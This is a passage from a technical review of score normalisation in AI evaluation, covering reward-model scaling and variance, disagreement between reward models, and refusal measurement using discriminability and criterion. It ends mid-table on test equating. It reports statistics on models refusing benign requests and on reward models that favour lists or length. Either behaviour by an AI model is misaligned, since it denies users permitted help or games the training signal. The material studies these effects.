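The rule can also select pairs that don't help the evaluator compare the models. If V's scaled gap is 0.8 and W's is 0.1, the disagreement is large, at 0.7, but both models score the same response higher. A model gets credit only when its ranking matches the judge's and the other model's doesn't, so neither gets credit for this pair.

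Luo and colleagues' ranking differs greatly from that of RewardBench 2, a benchmark with fixed test cases. The model they ranked last, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did much better on RewardBench 2. Their ranking remained stable when they changed the number of pairs or the random sample, and other judges mostly agreed with Claude's verdicts. None of these checks used a different scaling rule. Dividing each model's gaps by their standard deviation, instead of by the range of all its scores, would make the choice less sensitive to a single extreme response and remove the influence of C(x).

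### Rewards as percentiles of a base model's responses

*InfAlign* replaces each reward with a percentile rank, called the calibrated reward. This is the probability that the response has a higher reward than a random response to the same prompt from the base model (the language model before this stage of training), with ties counting half. Calibrated rewards depend only on the order of the original rewards, so C(x) and the scale don't affect them.

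*InfAlign* gives a practical reason for ranking responses within each prompt. For ten prompts, it compared a reward model's scores for 100 responses with their ranks, and the relationship varied between prompts. During training, the method estimates ranks by drawing 100 responses per prompt from the base model. The paper's error formula gives at least a 95% chance that every estimated rank for a given prompt is within 0.14 of the true rank, on a scale from 0 to 1.

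A theorem in *InfAlign* shows how much this conversion removes. It assumes that responses never tie and that any selection among sampled responses after training depends only on their ranks, as when a system generates several and returns the best. Once the developer has chosen a function of the ranks to use as the reward and a strength for the KL divergence penalty, the optimally trained model's win rate against the base model and its KL divergence from the base model are the same for every reward model and every base model.

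For example, suppose the developer uses the rank u itself as the reward, sets the penalty strength to 0.1, and samples a single response. Optimal training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(10u). The base model's ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the trained model's average rank, which is also its win rate, is

∫₀¹ u e^(10u) du / ∫₀¹ e^(10u) du = 0.90.

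The KL divergence is 1.30. A reward model that closely matched human judgement would give these two results, but so would one that simply scored longer responses higher, because the reward used in training is also used to pick the winning response.

A win rate measured this way therefore can't show which reward model is better, whether the base model was already safe, or how large the improvements were. To learn these things, an evaluator needs a judge other than the training reward, and raw severity scores as well as wins. *InfAlign* used a separate, larger model as the judge.

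The theorem is still useful for designing training, because researchers can test functions of the ranks on a simple simulated model and expect the results to carry over. *InfAlign* used this to prepare for attackers who ask repeatedly and keep the worst answer. A function that gives most weight to differences among the lowest ranks raised the win rate in comparisons of these worst answers by up to 5% over the best existing method.

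### Reward variance and training progress

Percentile ranks discard how widely a reward model separates responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can matter by comparing two properties of reward models. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model orders correctly. Reward variance is the variance of its rewards for a language model's own responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

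Training raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards. If all the likely responses get nearly the same reward, the language model has little to learn from, even if the rewards rank them perfectly. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles.

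To test the idea, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement and trained five others on preferences based on its scores. The five differed in the share of prompts whose training pairs came from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they would later guide. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model ranked responses in the same order as ArmoRM but gave them scores that were closer together.

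| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia with each of the six for one pass through the data, and measured the gain in the reward used for training and in ArmoRM's score. The next table shows how each property correlates with each gain.

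| Property of the reward model | Gain in training reward | Gain in ArmoRM's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy on both sets | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Reward variance predicted early progress well, and accuracy predicted it poorly. Training on the perfectly accurate model, which had little separation between its scores, raised ArmoRM's score much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes, even training on ArmoRM directly did worse than training on one of its imitators.

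These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow. Accuracy on Pythia's responses ranks the other five in the same order as reward variance does, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The artificial model proves that perfect accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't prove that accuracy is a poor guide to ordinary reward models. Razin and colleagues say that the negative correlations won't always appear.

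A second experiment, with four publicly available reward models, supports using both properties. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and these gains didn't carry over to the ground-truth reward. The best reward model also differed between language models, because reward variance depends on which responses the language model tends to give.

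Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, so Razin and colleagues first put the reward models on the same scale. The variances still ranged from 0.111 to 0.630. If they had used z-scores of Pythia's responses within each prompt, every variance would have been 1 and the property they were studying would have disappeared. Applying one formula to all of a reward model's scores removes the arbitrary unit but still shows how far apart the scores for responses to the same prompt are, relative to the model's range.

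The choice of pool still matters for such a formula. When scores from many prompts are z-scored together, large differences in C(x) between prompts increase the standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the variance within prompts. W and the shifted W make the same predictions, and both have a within-prompt variance of 0.625. After z-scoring over all four answers, that variance is 1 for W and 0.006 for the shifted W. Centring the scores within each prompt before calculating the standard deviation avoids this discrepancy.

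Reward variance matters for this kind of training, but not for every use of a reward model. If a system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest reward, the choice depends only on how the model ranks them. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use.

### How much do reward models disagree?

Some measures of disagreement mix real differences with arbitrary constants. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained independently on the same data scored the same responses, and the variance of the ten scores for a response ranged from 3 to 14. But raw scores can vary this much without any disagreement about which response is better if the models' constants differ. For example, W and the shifted W give the good answer to the first prompt scores of −0.5 and −10.5, which have a sample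 variance of 50. The variance of the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt would be more informative.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing only rankings. Each reward model ranks ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The paper then counts how many of the 45 pairs of responses to a prompt two models order differently, and how often the models rank the same response first. C(x) and the scale of the scores can't affect either figure.

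Comparisons of rankings have found large differences between reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of a word, and the models have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The rankings differed considerably even between models from the same developer. Some models also gave very low scores to words for identity groups, such as "Jews" and "homosexuals", which the researchers suggest may be a side effect of training models to avoid harmful text.

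A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced some of the disagreement between reward models to the language models they are built on. It found that reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. No order-preserving rescaling could remove this difference in rankings.

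Reward models can also disagree more as a language model is trained. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. Models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on data like their training data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time. As a language model was trained on one of the reward models, the reward models' rankings of its responses became less alike.

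On a summarisation task, responses chosen by the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the original language model's responses 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a typical single reward model. But an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. In a test of helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training with an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists, because the reward models in the ensemble all tended to score lists highly.

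## What do normalised refusal scores hide?

Normalising refusal scores within each model hides how readily that model refuses. Two versions of a model can get the same normalised score for every request even though one answers almost four times as many harmful requests as the other. Raw scores built from refusal words have a different weakness, because they partly measure how a model phrases its refusals.

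### Three ways to score refusal

The observed refusal rate is the most direct measure. The evaluator lets the model write full replies and counts the refusals, which requires a definition of refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In one example, a Qwen model wrote that it could not help with a harmful request and then outlined how to carry it out. That reply counts as a refusal under this definition, so the paper also uses a guard model to check whether replies are safe.

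How partial refusals are counted can also change which model scores higher. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the request in a fresh conversation. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour with 88.9% accuracy and Llama 3.1 405B with 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, at 79.7%. GPT-5.2 often declines one part of a request and helps with another, while Llama tends to refuse or comply in full.

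The other two measures don't need a full reply. One is the log-odds of the refusal words at the first token. If P is their total probability, the score is

ln(P / (1 − P)).

It is positive when the reply is more likely than not to open with a refusal word. The other measure is the log-probability that the reply opens with a fixed phrase. Llama 3.2 splits "I can't" into three tokens, so the score is

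ln p("I") + ln p("can", given "I") + ln p("'t", given "I can").

This score can't go above 0, and it has no natural cut-off between refusing and answering.

### How wording gets into the score

Suppose two models each refuse a request 90% of the time and never start any other reply with "I". The first always refuses with "I can't". The second starts 1% of its replies with "I can't" and 89% with "I'm sorry, but I can't". The first-token score for "I" is 2.20 for both models, but the phrase score for "I can't" is −0.11 for the first and −4.61 for the second. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows real refusals that fit the second pattern, with "sorry" as the third token and "cannot", "can" or "don" (from "don't") as the seventh.

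First tokens can identify refusals well if the evaluator chooses them for each model. Epifantsev and colleagues tested this on replies to their open questions. The word "I" opened 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen3-8B, they counted both "I" and "As", which together opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies.

Even such low false-alarm rates matter for a model that rarely refuses. Llama refused 10.1% of the time, and counting refusals by their opening words would give 11.6%. Qwen refused 1.3% of the time, and the same method would give 2.0%, which is too high by more than half. The test was also lenient, because Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss refusals worded differently.

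The same opening word can also begin different kinds of refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), "As" was the most common opening when Qwen3-1.7B declined a question for lack of knowledge rather than for safety. The paper calls an opening word "a propensity, not a guarantee".

Phrase scores have done worse in the one detailed check available. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* collected full replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labelled the refusals using a language model and human review. On a balanced sample, the phrase score for "I can't" achieved an AUROC of 0.764.

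The paper also fitted a linear model to predict the phrase score. The cut-offs that best separated refusals from other replies were between −28.2 and −25.7. Taken literally, a score of −28 means a probability below one in a trillion, yet the phrase covered about 88% of the refusals, so the score doesn't measure how willing the model is to refuse.

For reasoning models, the evaluator also has to choose when to measure refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tracked refusal signals inside six Qwen models that reason before they answer. The signal that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts stayed weak during the reasoning and jumped at the start of the visible answer. A score taken at the first token of the reasoning could therefore miss a refusal. Waiting for the answer means generating the reasoning first, which removes much of the saving in compute.

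### Separating discriminability from willingness to refuse

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why refusal rates differ. It assumes each request produces some tendency to refuse, and the model refuses when this tendency exceeds a threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average tendencies for harmful and benign requests, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. A higher c means the model refuses less.

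Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and FA (for false alarms) the refusal rate on benign ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p below it. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28.

Here are two variants of the same model:

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (H) | 90% | 61% |
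| Benign requests refused (FA) | 10% | 1.1% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| z(FA) | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Discriminability, d′ | 2.56 | 2.57 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 1.01 |

Variants A and B distinguish harmful requests from benign ones equally well, but B's threshold for refusing is one standard deviation higher. This is equivalent to B having a lower tendency to refuse every request. Suppose the refusal score measures this tendency, and B's score for every request is one standard deviation lower than A's. Both variants then rank the requests in the same order, so they have the same AUROC (about 0.965 under the theory's assumptions), and each request has the same within-model percentile and z-score in both. However, B answers 39% of harmful requests, while A answers only 10%.

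Whether A is the better variant depends on the purpose. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, among 100,000 requests A answers 10 harmful ones and refuses 9,990 benign ones, while B answers 39 harmful ones and refuses about 1,100 benign ones. An operator has to decide whether preventing 29 harmful answers is worth almost 8,900 extra refusals of benign requests. Normalised scores don't show this trade-off.

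B's rates are realistic. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.58 and a c of 0.97.

The refusal rate on harmful requests isn't enough by itself either. A third variant that refused 61% of harmful requests and 39% of benign ones would match B on harmful requests, but its d′ would be only 0.56. To make it refuse fewer benign requests, a developer would have to let it answer many more harmful ones.

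A change in the prompt can shift refusal in the same way that A differs from B. Epifantsev and colleagues traced the lack of refusals on multiple-choice questions to the instruction to reply with only a letter. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused in open form, adding this instruction cut the probability of the refusal word from about 0.5 to about 0.05. The model did answer these questions, usually with the letter of an option. Normalising the scores separately for prompts with and without the instruction would remove this drop in refusal from the comparison.

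Scores taken from a model's internal activity can hide the same thing. *EmoRSS* (2026), which studies how emotional language makes models refuse harmless requests, measures a model's position along an internal direction that separates refusal from compliance, then divides it by its standard deviation over ordinary requests. The resulting score suits measuring how far emotional wording pushes one model towards refusal. But the score doesn't show whether the model refuses, because one model might start refusing at 2 and another at 4.

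Weng, He and colleagues measure how much each part of a model adds to the refusal signal on harmful prompts, then subtract what it adds on harmless ones. This isolates the response to harm they wanted to study, but it cancels anything that makes the model refuse both kinds of prompt more. For some comparisons they also scale each model's total to one, which shows where in the network the signal arises. By this measure, the median share from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% before post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) to 64% after it. They warn that the scaling "does not support comparisons of absolute magnitude". Two models could have the same shares even if one produced ten times as much refusal signal as the other.

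### System prompts mostly move the criterion

A system prompt is a set of instructions a developer places before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether such prompts make models better at telling harmful requests from safe ones or just more likely to refuse.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity: a vague instruction, an explicit rule, and an explicit rule with a fallback for uncertain cases. Each level had three wordings, making 72 prompts in total. They ran these on 13 models with the same user requests, and calculated d′ and c for every combination of model, family and clarity level.

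The table shows partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. The second and third groups show whether the result depends on the choice of models and requests.

| Models and requests | Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| | Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |
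| Ten open-weight models, 850 requests | Prompt family | 0.063 | 0.360 |
| | Clarity | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | Prompt family | 0.060 | 0.215 |
| | Clarity | 0.013 | 0.098 |

Both factors changed the criterion (c) much more than discriminability (d′), and clarity had no statistically significant effect on d′ in any of the three analyses. The average c was 0.30 when prompts prioritised refusal and 0.55 when they prioritised answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. A model with a d′ of 2.37, close to the study's average, would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of benign ones at a c of 0.30, and 74% and 4% at a c of 0.55.

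Clearer instructions also made models refuse more, with c falling from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for explicit prompts with a fallback. A developer who saw only that the model refused more harmful requests might conclude that the clearer prompt had made it better at recognising harm. Converting refusal scores to percentiles separately for each prompt would hide almost all of the increase in refusals.

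Differences between models were much larger than differences between prompts. The choice of model had a partial η² of 0.914 for d′ and 0.942 for c, so comparing models only on d′ would leave out much of how they differ.

Because of cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each in this analysis. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe. The study adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total so that d′ stays finite when a refusal rate is 0 or 1. With one reply per request, a model that refused all eight unsafe requests and none of the 20 safe ones would get a d′ of 3.57. Refusing one safe request as well would lower it to 3.06. The study reports values of 4.08 for Gemini, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude, but such small samples can't support a ranking.

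The labels are another weak point. The analysis counts only outright refusals, not requests for clarification or safe alternatives, so a prompt that replaced refusals with safe alternatives would raise c without causing any harm. The automated judge also often failed to identify safe alternatives. In a check of 105 replies from the three frontier models, it agreed with a human rater on 18 of the 21 replies the rater labelled as refusals, but on only five of the 27 labelled as safe alternatives.

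### When d′ and c are misleading

The formulas assume that the tendency to refuse is normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and benign requests. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold changes d′ even though the model distinguishes the two kinds of request as well as before.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found unequal spreads in three language models answering factual questions. Cacioli used the probability of each answer as the evidence that it was correct, and plotted z(H) against z(FA) for many thresholds. Equal spreads would give a line with a slope of 1, but the reported slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84. Refusal decisions may behave differently from factual answers.

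If refusals had a slope of 0.6, raising A's threshold until it refused 1.1% of benign requests would leave it refusing 75% of harmful ones, not 61%, and would raise its d′ from 2.56 to 2.97. B refuses only 61% of harmful requests at that false-alarm rate, so it would be worse than A at ordering requests, even though its d′ at its own threshold is also 2.56. An evaluator who has continuous scores for both variants can check this by comparing their refusal rates on harmful requests at several matched false-alarm rates, as one would for harm detectors.

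Changing a model's settings or training can also change d′. Cacioli expected temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to move only the criterion. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 in tests moved the criterion but also increased AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15. The higher temperature had spread out the probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable, since the share of correct answers fell.

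In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, but it improved several models' answers on another task, judging whether negated statements were true. Neither task involves refusal, but the results are a reason to remeasure d′ for each variant instead of assuming that only the criterion has moved.

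Both measures also depend on which requests are used. If an evaluator tests A on benign requests that sound more dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and A refuses 30% of them, its d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.81 and its c from 0 to −0.38. A now appears worse at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones and more inclined to refuse, although it has not changed. Gondil found a similar effect in models' predictions of their own refusals. GPT-5.2 had a d′ of 1.78 on requests that it almost always answered and 0.51 on those that it usually answered but sometimes refused.

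In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that criteria from different benchmarks aren't comparable for this reason. To study when a model decides to act, for example by using a tool, they built questions for which a rule calculates how much an action would help. Zero means that the action makes the situation neither better nor worse, so every model's criterion has the same reference point. The criteria of two same-sized releases of Mistral-Small-24B fell on opposite sides of zero.

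Dong and colleagues also found a version of the wording problem when they reversed the questions so that "No" meant acting. Most models had seemed reluctant to act, but four of the 16 tested turned out mainly to prefer the word "No". The other 12 still seemed reluctant after a correction for this preference. Nobody has built an equivalent scale for harmful requests, where people disagree about what counts as harm. The practical solution for refusals is to compare variants on the same requests.

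### Filtering out refusals before scoring

Evaluators sometimes delete refusals and score only the remaining answers. This can hide a difference in refusal rates as completely as percentile ranks do. Suppose variants A and B each receive 1,000 harmful requests. A answers 100 and B answers 390, and a judge gives both sets of answers an average harm score of 0.6. The variants look equally harmful after filtering, but if refusals count as 0, the averages over all requests are 0.06 for A and 0.23 for B.

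The filtered averages also cover different requests. If the requests have the same order for both variants, from least to most likely to be refused, B answers the 100 that A answers and 290 more. To compare how harmful their answers are when both comply, the evaluator should use only the 100 requests that both answered, and report the refusal rates separately.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusal Is Not Scored* what filtering removes from audits of bias. They gave three models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about a social situation, such as renting someone a room, and the other asked what action to take. Each set produced 360 replies. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second,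 it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

After filtering, Llama had 29 answers left in the second set, 27 of them about Americans. The other two models had 60 about each nationality. Comparing the three models' average scores would therefore also have compared different mixes of prompts.

Keeping the refusals in the average didn't fix the audit, because the bias measures that distinguished between replies mostly scored a polite refusal as unbiased. The group that Llama refused more often therefore appeared to face less bias. With Llama as the judge, the rate of biased replies in the first set was 2.38 times as high for North Koreans as for Americans without the refusals, and 2.03 times as high with them. One dictionary of offensive words showed a wider gap when refusals were included, but only because it lists "can", which its software found in "I can't".

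Scoring a refusal as 0 makes sense when measuring how much harm a model's answers could do. It fails in a bias audit because refusing one group more often is itself unequal treatment. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias scores of completed answers.

Even that count depends on which characters the search pattern matches. Twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the original pattern looked for a straight one. Uncorrected, it would have counted those refusals as ordinary answers, and the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

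## How can evaluators tell a difference of scale from a real difference?

Evaluators usually can't tell from scores alone whether two models really differ or only the scales do. They need either something they know is the same on both sides, such as outputs scored on both scales, or a difference they introduced themselves. Researchers in genomics, machine translation and educational testing have faced the same problem, and safety evaluators can use their tests and remedies.

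### Testing whether samples share a distribution

Genomics laboratories measure the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample. Two samples can give different readings because the tissues differ or because the laboratory processed them differently. Quantile normalisation is meant to remove the effects of processing. It replaces each reading with the average of the readings at the same rank across all samples, so every sample ends up with the same distribution.

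The method assumes that the samples would have had the same distribution if the laboratory had processed them identically. That is reasonable when only a few genes differ between the groups. If many do, the method hides real differences and can create false ones, as in this invented example:

| Gene | Healthy tissue | Tumour | Healthy tissue, normalised | Tumour, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
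| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Genes 2 and 3 are each 6 units more active in the tumour, but the normalised difference is only 2. Gene 1 is equally active in both tissues, but normalisation makes it look 4 units less active in the tumour.

Hicks and Irizarry (2015), in *quantro*, proposed a way to test the assumption before normalising. Their test needs several samples from each group. It first checks whether the groups' medians differ and adjusts the samples accordingly. It then calculates

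F = variation between groups / variation within groups,

where variation is the average squared distance between the samples' quantile curves. To judge whether F is unusually large, the test shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often chance produces a value as high.

For immune cells from the lungs of smokers, non-smokers and people with asthma, the test found no overall difference (p = 0.562), so quantile normalisation was appropriate. For brain and liver tissue, it found a clear difference (p = 0.004). Hicks and Irizarry also ran simulations in which they knew which DNA sites differed between two groups. When 1% of sites differed, quantile normalisation led to 873 false discoveries, with or without the test. When 10% differed, always normalising led to 6,583 false discoveries, while normalising only when the test found no overall difference led to 4,887.

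An evaluator could treat several runs of each model as the samples, but three runs per model would be too few. Six runs can be divided into two labelled groups of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the labels doesn't change F, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per model, it is 2/70, or about 0.03. The evaluator should also compare the medians, because a pure difference in level would affect them but not F.

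Hicks and Irizarry stress that researchers can't tell from the data alone whether a difference comes from biology or from processing. One remedy is a spike-in control, a substance that the laboratory adds to every sample in a known amount. If its readings differ between samples, the cause must be technical.

The test can also miss a real difference that the laboratory has removed. If one tissue produces more RNA overall but the laboratory puts equal amounts of RNA from each tissue into the machine, the readings will look alike. A safety evaluator would make the same mistake by selecting 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model and comparing the models' average scores.

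### When one patient's result depends on the others

The PAM50 rule assigns each breast cancer to one of five subtypes based on the activity of 50 genes. Laboratories often rescale each gene's readings across a batch of patients before applying the rule. In *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction*, Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues (2014) tested whether this rescaling makes a patient's subtype depend on who else is in the batch.

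Researchers scaled the readings of 198 patients together to a range of 0 to 1 and recorded each patient's subtype. They then rescaled the same patients in random groups of 2 to 120. Some patients' subtypes changed, although their raw readings had not. In a second experiment, they used groups of 40 and varied the share of patients whose tumours lacked oestrogen receptors. The subtypes agreed best with the original ones when this share was close to 32%, as in the full set. *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine* (Leek, 2015), a blog post by one of the researchers, reports that up to 30% of predictions differed for the same patients with the same data.

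When Patil (2016) repeated the experiments without rescaling in *Assessing reproducibility and value in genomic signatures*, the problem disappeared. PAM50 can compare the order of the 50 genes within one patient with the typical order for each subtype, so it doesn't need other patients' readings. In a related test, a rule for predicting tumour grade was about as accurate without rescaling. When Patil built and tested the rule on the same type of equipment, its accuracy was 92% on low-grade tumours either way, and 67% with rescaling and 65% without on high-grade tumours.

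A safety evaluator can run a similar check by normalising the same outputs with different sets of other outputs and counting how many decisions or rankings change. If many change, a fixed reference pool would help, as it does for scores relative to other models.

But a normalisation can pass this check and still be unsuitable. Percentile ranks within each model pass because they don't use other models' scores, so they don't change when the evaluator adds or removes another model. However, they also remove every difference in level between models.

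### Raters who score different systems

WMT, an annual competition for machine translation, asks people to rate translations from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so the organisers convert each rater's scores to z-scores. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, shows that this can penalise a system for appearing alongside good competitors. In each batch below, one translation has a raw score of 50:

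| Scores in the batch | z-score of a translation rated 50 |
|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

The last batch could come from a lenient rater or contain better translations. The z-score treats both cases as leniency.

This mattered less when almost every batch contained translations from every system, because a strong competitor affected all the other systems about equally. In 2019, WMT began showing raters whole documents for some languages. Each batch held only about 100 sentences, so many systems no longer appeared in the same batch.

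Knowles recalculated the rankings as if nobody had rated the human translations that the organisers had mixed in. If z-scores corrected only for raters' strictness, this wouldn't change the order of the remaining systems. The order changed in 18 of 25 rankings based on whole documents and in 4 of 21 based on separate sentences. Removing the top system instead changed the order in 17 of the 25 document rankings and none of the 21 sentence rankings.

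Knowles also kept the human translations but divided their scores by up to 10 to simulate a weaker competitor. In the 2020 English–German ranking, the system AFRL was significantly better than PROMT_NMT when the divisor was 1.25 or 1.5, and significantly worse when it was 2. Neither system's raw scores had changed. Many of the changes Knowles found were smaller, such as two nearly tied systems swapping places.

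One solution Knowles proposes is for every rater to score the same calibration set. Evaluators would then use each rater's mean and standard deviation on that set to rescale the rater's other scores. A strict rater would have a low mean on the calibration set, while a rater whose other scores were low only because they received poor translations would not. This works only if each rater uses the scale the same way on the calibration set as on the other translations.

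Calibration shouldn't remove every difference between raters. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, point out that an ideal translation in one dialect may be wrong in another. Two judges of harm can likewise disagree because they follow different policies, and rescaling their scores won't settle which policy is right.

### Separating a strict judge from poor outputs

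Language models used as judges also differ in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score the same 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although every judge's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. The gap must come from the judges because they all scored the same essays. If each had scored different essays, the gap could also have come from differences in essay quality.

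The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational measurement, makes this precise. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

ln[P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ.

Here θ is the summary's quality and ρ is the rater's severity. The other two terms are the difficulty of scoring well on the aspect being rated, such as fluency, and the difficulty of moving from score c to the next one. If one rater's severity is 1 unit higher than another's, that rater's log-odds are 1 lower for every summary, and evaluators can detect the difference when both raters score the same summaries.

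Suppose two raters have no summaries in common and no third rater links them. Adding 1 to the first rater's severity and 1 to the quality of every summary they scored leaves θ − ρ unchanged. The ratings therefore fit a strict rater with good summaries exactly as well as a lenient rater with poor ones, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

A single severity figure doesn't always describe how judges differ. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of one judge that uses all five points of a scale and another that uses only the top three. Subtracting a constant from the second judge's scores wouldn't recover distinctions it never made among poor outputs.

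### How testing programmes equate scores

Examination boards face this problem with each new version of a test. If this year's average is lower, the students may be weaker or the questions harder. Test equating adjusts scores for unintended differences in difficulty, so that it doesn't matter which version a student took.

Equipercentile equating matches scores with the same percentile rank. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the formula

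e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)),

where F(x) is the share of a population that scores x or less on version X, and G is the same function for version Y. If 70% of students score 60 or less on X and 70% score 66 or less on Y, a 60 on X counts as a 66 on Y.

This is the same arithmetic as quantile normalisation, but the examination board first makes sure that F and G describe equally able students. It can give both versions to the same students or randomly assign each student to one version. Any difference between F and G, apart from chance, then comes from the tests. The board can apply the resulting conversion to later students, and if they do better, their converted scores will be higher.

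If the groups may differ in ability, both need to answer some of the same questions, known as anchor items. Suppose two classes take different tests that share 20 questions:

| | First class, test X | Second class, test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the whole test | 70 | 60 |
| Standard deviation on the whole test | 10 | 10 |
| Average on the shared questions | 12 | 14 |
| Standard deviation on the shared questions | 4 | 4 |

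The second class is stronger and took a harder test. Its average on the shared questions, 14, is half a standard deviation above the first class's. Half a standard deviation above average on X is 75, so a 60 on Y corresponds to about 75 on X. Matching the average scores on X and Y would instead make a 60 on Y equal to a 70 on X, and the classes would wrongly seem equally able.

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set out five requirements for equating. The right-hand column applies them to two harm detectors:

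| Requirement | What it means for two harm detectors |
|---|---|
| Same construct | Both measure the same kind of harm |
| Equal reliability | Both are equally consistent |
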